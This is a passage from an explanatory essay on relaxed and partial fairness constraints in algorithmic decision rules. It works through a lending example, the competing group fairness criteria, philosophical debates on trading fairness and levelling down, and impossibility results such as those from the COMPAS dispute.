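# Relaxed and Partial Fairness Constraints in Algorithmic Decision Rules

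## Decision rules, fairness criteria and what it means to relax one

An algorithmic decision rule turns what an organisation knows about a person into a decision, such as whether to lend to them, interview them or detain them. Most of these rules rest on a prediction, because the organisation has to decide before it knows the fact that matters to it, such as whether a borrower will repay. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies when such decisions treat people fairly, and it spans computer science, philosophy and law. Much of its work concerns groups. A group fairness criterion requires some measurable rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. Organisations and regulators often ask for less than full equality, and this weaker requirement is called a relaxed or partial fairness constraint.

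According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the literature took off with a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings could be true because the two groups had different base rates, meaning that a different share of each group reoffended. Computer scientists soon proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool can almost never achieve both kinds of equality. Anyone who wants equality between groups therefore has to decide which kind they want and how much of it.

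### From a score to a decision

A bank deciding on a loan application wants to know whether the applicant would repay (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). The bank does not know Y, so it uses a statistical model that takes the application form and credit history and produces a score p, the estimated probability that Y = 1. The estimate is never perfect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists measurement errors, missing variables and the traces of biased past decisions among the reasons. The decision rule then turns p into a decision D, where D = 1 means that the bank grants the loan and D = 0 that it refuses. The simplest rule is a single cut-off, with D = 1 if p lies above it and D = 0 otherwise.

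Where the cut-off should lie depends on what the bank stands to gain and lose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, imagine a lender for whom a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Count the gain as 1 unit, the loss as 6 and a refusal as 0. The expected value of lending to an applicant with score p is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 6 = 7p − 6

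which is above zero when p is greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. The applicant's group appears nowhere in this calculation. Someone with a score of 0.9 is worth 0.3 units to the bank on average, whichever group they belong to. A bank that cares only about its own utility, meaning the expected value of its decisions to itself, therefore has no reason to move the cut-off for anybody.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give the general form of the cut-off. Let u₁₀ be the utility of a positive decision about someone with Y = 0, and likewise for the other three combinations. If the bank prefers to lend to people who will repay and refuse people who will not, its best cut-off is −β/α, where α = u₁₁ − u₁₀ + u₀₀ − u₀₁ and β = u₁₀ − u₀₀. In the lending case α is 7 and β is −6, so the cut-off is again 6/7.

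The argument requires p to be accurate within each group. If people with a raw credit score of 620 default more often in one group than in another, the most profitable cut-offs on that score can differ by group. *Classification* therefore treats "maximum profit" and "single threshold" as separate strategies in its study of American credit scores.

### Four criteria and one table

One cut-off for everyone does not produce equal results for everyone. Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups, and the bank's model is accurate but crude: it gives every applicant a score of either 0.9 or 0.6. Half of group A scores 0.9, and a quarter of group B does. The bank lends to the people at 0.9. With these invented numbers, the expected counts are:

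| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 90 | 45 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 5 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 60 | 90 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 60 |
| All applicants | 200 | 200 |

(A real bank never observes the two "refused" rows and has to estimate them.) The base rate is 75% in group A and 67.5% in group B.

Statistical parity, also known as independence, requires

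P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

This criterion requires that the same share of each group get a loan. Here the shares are 50% and 25%, so the gap is 25 percentage points and the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.5. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this criterion. First, a bank could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, where base rates differ, even a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it by lending to exactly the people who will repay. In this example, that bank would approve 75% of group A and 67.5% of group B.

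Their own proposal was equalized odds, also known as separation:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalized odds requires that, among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan (equal true positive rates), and likewise among people who would default (equal false positive rates). The bank meets neither condition. Its true positive rates are 60% (90 out of 150) for one group and 33% (45 out of 135) for the other, and its false positive rates are 20% and about 8%.

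Equal opportunity keeps only the half of this that concerns people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).

A creditworthy applicant should have the same chance of a loan in either group. The bank fails here too, at 60% against 33%.

Sufficiency swaps the decision and the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, B), for d = 1 and for d = 0.

One fairness criterion requires that, among people who received the same decision, the same share in each group would repay. The bank meets it, since 90% of approved applicants and 60% of refused applicants would repay in both groups. This is a modest achievement, because even a model trained only for accuracy tends to produce scores that mean roughly the same thing in each group. The rates match exactly only because the invented model has just two scores. *Classification* points out that with a finely graded score, the repayment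 rates of approved applicants can differ between groups once a cut-off is applied, even if each score is accurate in both groups.

The same 400 decisions therefore fail three criteria and satisfy one, which is the kind of conflict behind the COMPAS dispute. Here the positive outcome is repayment and the positive decision is to grant the loan. Credit analysts often code default as the "positive" outcome instead, because they are trying to detect it, and this swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

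### The constrained problem

Meeting a fairness criterion is easy if nothing else matters. A bank that refuses everybody has equal true and false positive rates of zero. The problem becomes interesting when the decision maker also wants something, and Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, write it in the form that most of the field uses:

choose the decision rule that maximises E(U), subject to FC

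where E(U) is the decision maker's expected utility and FC is the fairness constraint, for instance one of the four equations above. Hardt and colleagues pose the same problem with the sign reversed, minimising an expected loss.

Without the constraint, the bank earns 135 units from repaid loans and loses 90 on defaults, for an expected profit of 45. To achieve statistical parity, it can lend to more people in group B or to fewer in group A. The remaining applicants in group B all have a score of 0.6, and each loan to them loses 1.8 units on average. Turning away someone in group A with a score of 0.9 forgoes only 0.3 units. The cheapest way to achieve parity is therefore to refuse 50 of these group A applicants, perhaps by lot. Both groups then have an approval rate of 25%, profit falls to 30, and nobody in group B gains a loan. Philosophers call this levelling down, and with other numbers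 it might not happen. The new rule also breaks sufficiency, which the old one met, because 70% of the refused applicants in group A would have repaid, against 60% in group B.

The bank would not need a lottery if its scores were finer. The best rule under statistical parity or equal opportunity gives each group its own cut-off, and *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that cut-off rules are still optimal when a criterion needs to hold only approximately. The drawback is that two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions because of their group.

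### Three things called relaxation

The word "relaxation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and authors switch between them. *Classification* uses it for adding some slack to statistical parity and, later in the same chapter, for equalising one error rate instead of the two that the full criterion requires. The computer scientists Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg use it to mean a mathematical approximation. These operations call for different kinds of justification.

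The most familiar one is allowing a gap. The criterion stays as it is, but it need only hold up to a tolerance ε:

|P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)| ≤ ε.

A criterion can also be relaxed with a ratio, by requiring the lower rate to be at least γ times the higher. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines sets γ to 0.8. Other criteria can be relaxed too. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compares the best rule under strict equalized odds with the best rule when the error rates may differ by up to 0.05.

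"Partial fairness" covers any point on this scale between ignoring a criterion and meeting it in full. For Baumann and Heitz, γ = 0 leaves the decision maker unconstrained, γ = 1 requires parity, and every value in between is a partial fulfilment. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) covers the same range by penalising the decision maker for the gap. At zero penalty the best rule maximises utility alone, and as the penalty grows without limit the rule approaches full parity. For the bank, a tolerance of 0.25 or more changes nothing. At ε = 0.10 the bank approves 70 people in group A and 50 in group B, for a profit of 36. At a minimum ratio of 0.8 it could approve 62 in group A. At ε = 0 it approves 50 in each group, for a profit of 30.

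*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives two reasons for relaxing a criterion: strict equality may be impossible in the application at hand, or it may not be required. The first reason justifies only the part of the gap that nobody can remove. The second means that someone has judged the remaining inequality acceptable, which is a moral or political choice. In the bank's case, moving from ε = 0 to ε = 0.10 gives 20 more people in group A a loan and the bank 6 more units, but leaves the groups' approval rates 10 points apart. These figures don't determine whether the gains justify the gap.

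A criterion can also be relaxed by narrowing what it compares, without permitting a gap in the comparisons that remain. The standard example is equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduce as "a possible relaxation" of equalized odds. In the bank's table, it drops the comparison of 20% with 8% among people who would default, but still requires exact equality among people who would repay, where the rates are 60% and 33%. Justifying this kind of relaxation requires a claim about which inequalities matter.

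Baumann and Heitz spell out that claim by arguing that a fairness criterion compares people who have an equal moral claim to some benefit, and may leave out people whose unequal treatment raises no issue of fairness. If only those who would repay deserve a loan, then equal true positive rates are enough. They reason in the same way about jail, where Black and white defendants who would not have reoffended must be equally likely to be detained, but differences in mistaken release do not count as unfair. They also note that a loan someone cannot repay may harm the borrower, and if it does, fairness covers the distribution of that harm as well. The bank's would-be defaulters in group A are more than twice as likely to receive such a loan as those in group B, so on this view the narrowed criterion overlooks an unequal harm. Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity usually leaves the decision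 maker with more utility than equalized odds, but a tolerance would do that too, so the extra utility cannot justify this particular narrowing.

The remaining sense of "relax" comes from computing. A decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, and training methods that improve a model through many small adjustments cannot work directly with a jump, so programmers replace the true constraint with a surrogate. A common surrogate compares how far, on average, each group's scores lie above or below the cut-off, whereas the true criterion counts how many people are above it. The surrogate gap can be zero even when approval rates differ widely. Suppose half of group A scores 0.95 and half scores 0.45, while everyone in group B scores 0.7. Both groups average 0.7, so the surrogate gap is zero whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.86, the bank approves half of group A and nobody in group B. With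 a cut-off of 0.6, it approves half of group A and all of group B.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that such linear surrogates are in general insensitive to the position of the cut-off, and showed that a model can satisfy the surrogate perfectly while being highly unfair. A better surrogate helps a good deal. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, trained models on two benchmark datasets with various required minimum impact ratios. When they used an ordinary S-shaped curve to approximate the jump, the models fell well short of the required ratios. When they made the curve fifty times steeper, the achieved ratios closely matched the required ones. The earlier shortfall came from approximation error rather than a decision to accept lower ratios.

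A reason for one of these moves is not a reason for the others. If equal approval rates would cost the bank a third of its profit, that may be a reason to allow some gap, but it does not show that inequality among people who would default is harmless. If people who would default have no claim to a loan, that may be a reason to leave them out of the comparison, but not to approve creditworthy applicants in group B five percentage points less often than those in group A. If the software cannot handle a jump, that is a reason to train with a smooth curve, but not to accept whatever gap the finished rule has.

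All three can occur in one system. Lohaus and colleagues discuss models that aim for equal opportunity, allow a tolerance on the true gap, and are trained with a surrogate. If creditworthy applicants in group B still fare worse under such a model, the shortfall may be within the chosen tolerance, or it may come from the surrogate's error. The bank has to count actual decisions to find out which.

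## Whether fairness may be traded against other values

Suppose the bank checks its decisions and finds that its surrogate worked as intended. Creditworthy applicants in group B get loans five percentage points less often than those in group A, only because the bank chose to allow a gap of that size in order to earn more. Whether the choice is defensible depends partly on what kind of value fairness is. If fairness is one good among many, the bank may be able to accept a little less of it in return for something else. If it is a limit on how anyone may pursue their goals, the extra earnings are irrelevant.

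### Fairness as one value among several

Philosophers use the word pluralism for the view that several different things matter and that none of them reduces to the others. It leads to a simple argument for trading:

1. Fairness matters, and so do other things, such as safety, welfare and privacy.
2. Beyond some point, a decision maker can get more of one only by giving up some of another.
3. No single one of these values outweighs every possible gain in the rest.
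4. So a decision maker may sometimes accept some unfairness in order to gain enough of something else.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, imagine a court choosing between three tools that estimate whether a defendant would endanger the public if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. Option B spreads its errors evenly across groups but makes slightly more of them in every group. Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data. The court must therefore give up some fairness, accuracy or privacy. Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that where the law sets no clear priority, an algorithm that makes well-considered trade-offs should count as "fair enough".

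Making a decision rule fairer often doesn't require giving anything up. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a health care tool that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had more often gone without treatment, partly for financial reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients and the tool steered doctors towards offering them less care. A better measure of illness could probably have reduced the bias without making the tool less fair in any other way. Similarly, a bank that allows a five-point gap before looking for better data doesn't yet know whether closing the gap would require giving anything up.

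John Broome is also a pluralist, but of a stricter kind. On his account, some of the reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning duties owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good is indivisible, a lottery can replace proportional shares, with better odds for people with stronger claims. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers someone who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing it because the greater good is enough to override fairness. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, describes the same conflict in rationing medical resources.

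A loan is an indivisible good too. If all creditworthy applicants have equally strong claims to one, they should all have the same chance, and a five-point gap treats group B unfairly. A large enough benefit could justify this unfairness, but that would not make the rule fair enough. Nobody has grounds to complain about a rule that is fair enough, but if the bank has overridden fairness, the creditworthy people it turned away seem to keep their complaint, and the bank has a reason to shrink the gap as soon as that becomes cheaper. Broome's example sets five lives against one, so it shows that something can override fairness, but not that a lender's profit can.

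The theory also doesn't determine how large a gap to allow. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015) argue in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims* that the odds a fair lottery would need are almost impossible to calculate. A bank would need the same kind of numbers to justify a gap of five points rather than three by comparing claims.

### Fairness as a side constraint

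The main alternative to pluralism treats fairness as a side constraint, a term from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a rule that limits what people may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, and they don't reach this view by adding up lives. The same could be true of discrimination. On this view, people have a right not to be worse off because of their race or sex, and gains to other people do not cancel that right, however large they are. If a permitted gap makes people worse off because of their race or sex, no amount of profit or safety can make it acceptable.

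Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that American discrimination law works as a side constraint, like the rules that govern farming. Farmers work to produce food, not fairness, but they must change any method that breaks the law. He adds that a constraint that always overrides other goals has to be a threshold, so that farmers who meet it can go back to growing food. If people also had to maximize fairness, every activity the law covers would become a project for producing fairness.

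The threshold Nachbar finds in the law is mainly a ban on intentional discrimination, not a limit on the size of a gap. A limit on size would allow a tolerance without any trading, because gaps above it would be forbidden whatever their benefits and gaps below it would need no justification. Under the law he describes, a difference in outcomes can prompt a court to ask for the employer's reasons, but courts do not weigh the harm to a group against the benefit to the business, and they let large disparities stand when the practice behind them serves efficiency. He also holds that deliberately tuning an algorithm to produce racially balanced outcomes is illegal, although an organisation may reject a model because of its disparities and then develop another. If groups A and B were racial groups, giving each its own cut-off could therefore break the constraint, even though it narrows the gap.

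The best reply to the side-constraint argument is that the bank's original single cut-off treated nobody worse because of their group. Nobody in group B would have done better with the same score in group A. The 25-point gap is a difference between two groups, and rights of the kind Nozick had in mind belong to individuals. A side constraint would completely rule out demanding higher scores from group B, however small the extra demand, but it doesn't obviously rule out unequal approval rates.

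Treating fairness as a side constraint may even count against reducing gaps between groups. At a tolerance of 10 points, the bank refuses 30 people in group A who scored 0.9, while it approves everyone in group B with that score. Those 30 people are worse off because of their group. Someone who sees non-discrimination as a right to the same treatment for the same score should object to this rule, and would object even more at a tolerance of zero, where the bank refuses 50 such people. So whether a side constraint requires the bank to close the gap depends on what people have a right to.

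### Levelling down

The bank's strict-parity rule has another problem, which is that it levels down. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, made levelling down the basis of an objection to equality itself. Lang, in *Levelling down revisited*, explains that the target is the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The objection goes like this:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in at least one respect, whatever the method.
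2. One method is to make the better-off worse off without helping anyone.
3. A change that harms some people and helps nobody does not make things better in any respect.
4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Many egalitarians answer that they care about welfare as well as equality. They think levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect, because it increases equality, but usually worse overall, because it reduces welfare. Parfit (2012) thought this answer was not enough, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

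Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection by rejecting its assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Many people think it is bad when cruel people flourish and kind people suffer, and they would think so even if correcting it benefited no one. If that makes sense, equality can also be good in some respect without being good for any particular person. The objection also does not apply to people who oppose inequality only when somebody has wrongly caused it. Many critics of unequal lending probably hold this view, since they object to how the inequality came about.

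The philosophical dispute matters less for choosing a decision rule than it might seem, because even a committed egalitarian can agree that the bank's parity rule is worse overall.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) show how easily fairness software can harm one group without helping another. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first change some of its least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and the developers continue until the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit. They could close the remaining gap by changing predictions for white patients from high risk to low risk, but more white patients would then go without follow-up care, and no Black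 patient would be better off.

Software takes this further step because a requirement of equal rates doesn't specify how high they should be. They can be equal at 90%, at 50% or at zero. The usual method picks the most accurate option with equal rates. The way to equalize them that loses the least accuracy is to change the predictions the model is least sure about in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also report a study of computer vision by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods reduced the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group. The size of the gap alone would not show that decline.

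The levelling-down objection applies most clearly when the good is not scarce. Correctly predicting one patient's cancer doesn't reduce another's chance of a correct prediction, and the bank can lend to one applicant without refusing another as long as it has enough money. But if an employer has 20 interview slots, refusing a candidate from one group frees a slot for a candidate from another, so taking something from the better-off group is not always levelling down.

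Mittelstadt and colleagues consider some defences of levelling down even in those cases. In Benton County, Oregon, officials facing a lawsuit over same-sex marriage stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the courts had settled the matter. They aimed to speed up equal marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood this. A developer could similarly limit a model's performance for the better-served group to put pressure on whoever wants to deploy it. But such a protest needs a purpose and an end date, and fairness software has neither. Levelling down can also demean a disadvantaged group. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which treated everyone equally but showed Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

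### What Hu and Chen proved

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical version of this worry. Its theorem is more limited than the claim people sometimes take from it, that stricter fairness constraints make groups worse off. The theorem concerns a support vector machine, a model that separates positive from negative decisions with a flat boundary. The fairness constraint caps the covariance between people's group and their distance from the boundary at ε. A group's welfare is the share of its members who receive a positive decision.

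Hu and Chen then lower ε step by step and track what happens to each person. Over some ranges of ε, nobody's decision changes. The model fits its training data less well, so the decision maker loses a little, and neither group gains. At certain points a decision does change, and they give the conditions under which the only change is that someone loses a positive decision, whether they had received it rightly or wrongly. From these cases they prove that a decision maker who always prefers the result with the smaller ε will violate the Pareto principle, which requires a planner to prefer one option to another whenever everyone affected does.

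So the theorem rules out always choosing the stricter constraint, but it doesn't show that stricter constraints usually hurt, or that they hurt any given group. When Hu and Chen ran the analysis on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records, the constraint made a difference only for ε below about 0.175. As ε shrank within that range, the groups' welfare went up at some points and down at others.

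Two features of the set-up limit what it can show about the bank. The covariance constraint is a linear surrogate of the kind that Lohaus and colleagues criticised, so a smaller ε does not guarantee a smaller gap in approval rates, and some of the perverse results may come from the surrogate rather than from equality. Hu and Chen expect similar results for many other surrogates, but those results could also come from the surrogates. The welfare measure also counts every positive decision as a benefit, including a loan to someone who will default.

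### A tolerance or a different aim

People often argue for relaxing a fairness constraint to avoid levelling down, because a bank that may keep a gap in approval rates can reject fewer people in group A. The bank's figures show how well this argument holds. Of the two further rules below, one sets a minimum approval rate of 30% for each group without limiting the gap, and the other reaches parity by lending to more people in group B.

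| Rule | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Gap in approval rates | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 50 | 25 points | 45 |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 70 | 50 | 10 points | 36 |
| Strict parity at least cost | 50 | 50 | none | 30 |
| At least 30% approved in each group | 100 | 60 | 20 points | 27 |
| Strict parity by lending more to group B | 100 | 100 | none | −45 |

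With a tolerance of 10 points, the bank still turns away 30 people in group A for nobody's benefit, compared with 50 without the tolerance. Only a tolerance of 25 points would end this levelling down, and a tolerance that large is no constraint at all. If the constraint is relaxed to avoid levelling down, that aim gives little reason to stop at 10 points.

The minimum rate eliminates levelling down. Compared with the least costly way of reaching strict parity, it lowers the bank's profit by only 3 more units, and 60 more people get loans. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call minimum rate constraints. When they tried it on the Adult data, the rate of positive decisions for women rose to match the rate for men, which did not have to fall. They acknowledge that this approach typically loses more accuracy than ordinary methods do for the same degree of equality.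 The problem is worse for the bank, which would go out of business if it lent to group B until the rates matched.

A minimum rate also has drawbacks. In the bank's case it leaves a gap of 20 points, which is a real loss to someone who thinks inequality matters in its own right. The additional loans may also harm some borrowers, since the ten extra borrowers in group B all have a score of 0.6 and about four of them will default. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, warn that enforcing a fairness metric can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Raising group B's approval rate helps the group only if the roughly six borrowers who repay gain more than the roughly four who default lose.

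*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that people with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness even if each of them gets nothing. By that standard, a bank that refuses everybody would be fair. According to *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths*, several later philosophers have argued for adding a non-comparative part to Broome's theory, so that it matters how well people do as well as how they compare. Anyone persuaded by the levelling-down objection has a reason to make the same addition to a decision rule by specifying what each group should get, which a larger ε doesn't do.

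### Who bears the remaining gap

The usual formula for a tolerance doesn't specify which group may be behind. But a rule that maximises profit will produce the most profitable gap within the limit. At a tolerance of 10 points, the bank leaves group B exactly 10 points behind, and unless the scores change, group B will be behind next year as well.

Calling the permitted gap ε a "tolerance" is misleading when the gap consistently disadvantages one group. A packer who may be up to 15 grams out on a kilogram of flour has a margin for error, and customers get slightly more one week and slightly less the next. If the packer sets the machine to 985 grams, every customer gets less than a kilogram, and the shortfall is no longer an error. People accept margins for error because some random variation is unavoidable and because it doesn't always hurt the same people. Neither reason applies to a gap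 that a computer program reliably produces at one group's expense, so whoever chooses ε needs a reason they could give to that group in particular. Even a small ε can affect many people. If 100,000 creditworthy people from group B apply to a lender, a five-point gap in approval rates means that it refuses 5,000 people who would have had loans at group A's rate.

The lender can reply that it has nothing against group B, since the direction of the gap comes from the scores and the gap would be wider without the constraint. This answers an accusation of malice, but it doesn't give the 5,000 people a reason why they should bear the gap. A more practical response would be to aim for a gap of zero and use the tolerance only when checking the results, where random variation does occur. In the bank's case, however, moving from 10 points to zero would deny loans to another 20 people in group A without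 benefiting group B. The complaint about who bears the gap is strongest where closing it would help those people.

### Gaps that accumulate

Decisions often come in series. An employer may screen applications, then set a test, then hold interviews. Suppose each stage satisfies a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, and 1,000 people from each group apply. If half of group A passes each stage, 500, 250 and then 125 remain. If 40% of group B passes each stage, the numbers are 400, 160 and 64. The impact ratio for the whole process is 64/125, or

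0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

Every stage meets the standard, but members of group B are about half as likely to get the job. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, each of the three stages would need a ratio of about 0.93.

The figure of 0.512 is the worst result that the three limits allow, and the actual result could be better. If the first stage was too hard on group B, the people from group B who passed it may be stronger candidates and pass the later stages more often. But if every stage disadvantages the same group as much as its limit allows, as a series of profit-maximising rules might, the shortfalls multiply. A separate standard for each stage can't prevent this, and a reason that justifies one gap may not justify three.

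Gaps can also add up across different parts of life. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, uses the example of left-handed people. If a single employer turned them away, that would be arbitrary and somewhat odd. But if they also had trouble getting into school, borrowing money and renting a home, handedness would start to determine their place in society. Race and sex have worked this way in many societies. A lender that allows a small gap between racial groups adds to existing gaps in schools, jobs and housing. A gap of the same size would matter much less for a group that did well everywhere else.

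The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's related argument about compounding injustice starts from the claim that people who suffered an injustice should not suffer again because of its effects. Suppose that group B has fewer applicants with a score of 0.9 because earlier lenders refused to serve the neighbourhoods where they lived, which left their families with less wealth. Even if the scores are accurate, when the bank refuses someone for a low score, it uses the result of the old injustice as its reason for a new disadvantage. On this view the bank has at least some duty to avoid that, and the history of a gap matters as well as its size. The argument is also the best available answer to the point that nobody in group B would have done better with the same score in group A, because in group A they might have had a different score.

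It is hard to know where such a duty stops. *Relative notions of fairness* notes that, at the extreme, the duty could require a bank to act as if centuries of oppression had never happened and make a large loan to someone who can't repay it. The duty seems more reasonable for an employer who can train people on the job. Another question is who should pay. A decision maker that compensates for past injustice either bears the cost itself or passes it on to the people it makes decisions about. If the state compensated for it through better schools and redistribution, taxpayers would bear the cost. Someone can accept that group B's low scores result from injustice and still think that repairing it isn't mainly a bank's job. Even so, the argument gives the bank a reason to keep the gap smaller than it would if it considered only profit.

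### Whose benefit justifies the gap

The gains from giving up some fairness discussed so far have been of several kinds. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) measure the decision maker's utility separately from that of the decision subjects. They use the subjects' utility to define a fair distribution, then compare the fairness of each available rule with its utility to the decision maker. How strongly to pursue fairness when the two conflict is a choice about values, and they want whoever makes it to do so openly. They don't prescribe an answer, but separating the two utilities makes it harder to present a gain for the decision maker, such as a bank, as a gain for everyone.

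Private profit is the weakest justification. Moving from strict parity to a 10-point tolerance earns the bank 6 units, and it's hard to see why applicants in group B should accept a lower approval rate for the sake of its shareholders. On Nachbar's reading, American law gives businesses a good deal of room here, but that doesn't settle whether the trade is fair. A better argument is that borrowers bear some of the cost of strict parity. Bambauer and Zarsky ask how much it is fair to raise interest rates for all borrowers to pay for a less accurate model. If the 6 units would otherwise come from borrowers, including those in group B, the bank has a real argument, though it needs evidence that the savings reach them. The bank also has a stronger case when its survival is at stake, because a lender that loses 45 units on every round of applications will soon be unable to lend to anyone.

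Public safety is a more serious reason. Suppose that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, a court's risk tool detains those from one group somewhat more often, and the court accepts this gap because closing it would mean more violent crime. The people protected from that crime have strong claims of their own, and some of them belong to the group detained more often. This is closer to Broome's choice between five people and one, but the rescuer in his example fails to help one person, whereas the court, to protect others, locks up someone who would have done nothing wrong. If fairness is ever a side constraint, it is plausibly one here, and a court would first have to show that it couldn't get the same safety in another way. Sometimes it can, as in Bambauer and Zarsky's Option C, though with some loss of privacy.

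The case for allowing a gap is strongest when the benefit goes to decision subjects and allowing it harms no one in the worse-off group. In the cancer-screening system, for example, once the developers have done what they can for Black patients, leaving white patients' results alone saves lives, and missing more cancers among white patients would not help any Black patient. The developers could explain this gap honestly to Black patients. Those patients could still demand more resources and better data, but not equality achieved by making white patients' results worse.

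Closing a gap can also fail to help in less obvious ways. Weerts and colleagues describe a test for a deadly disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects, so more positive decisions help a group only if they go to the right people. According to *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), the main result of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* is that adding a fairness constraint doesn't guarantee long-term improvements for the group it is supposed to benefit.

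Lenders and employers have an incentive to present their own cases as similar to the cancer system. The bank could truthfully say that the cheapest way to close its gap in approval rates would hurt group A and do nothing for group B. But the bank chose that method. It could instead approve some of the people in group B who scored 0.6, about three in five of whom would repay. That would cost the bank money, so its reason for keeping the gap would be profit.

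## Whether approximate fairness is the right aim when full fairness is out of reach

The bank keeps its gap because closing it would cost money, but a decision maker has a better excuse when closing the gap is impossible. If base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a rule that fully meets one fairness criterion usually has to miss another, and someone who cares about both may want a rule that comes close to meeting each. Whether that aim is sensible depends on how close a rule can come and on whether coming closer to a criterion makes a rule fairer.

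### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the dispute about COMPAS to one equation. The positive decision here is a "high risk" label, which is bad news for whoever gets it, and Y = 1 means that the defendant reoffends. Four rates describe how such a tool performs in a group:

- The base rate, written p in this equation, is the share of the group who reoffend.
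- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with the high-risk label who reoffend.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.

Any three of these determine the fourth:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A tool can have the same PPV and FNR for two groups but different FPRs if the groups' base rates differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.7, the FNR is 0.3, and each group has 1,000 defendants. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the tool correctly labels 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend as high risk. Those 350 are 70% of everyone with the label, so the tool also wrongly labels 150 of the 500 who won't reoffend, an FPR of 30%. In a group with a base rate of 40%, the tool correctly labels 280 people and wrongly labels 120 of the 600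 who won't reoffend, an FPR of 20%. A court that wants equal PPV and equal FNR at these levels has to accept the 10-point gap in FPR.

In the records ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of almost two, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

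Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend whichever group they belong to. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

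(1 − p)x + py = p.

A base rate of 50% gives x + y = 1, and a base rate of 40% gives 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. The only values that solve both equations are x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions.

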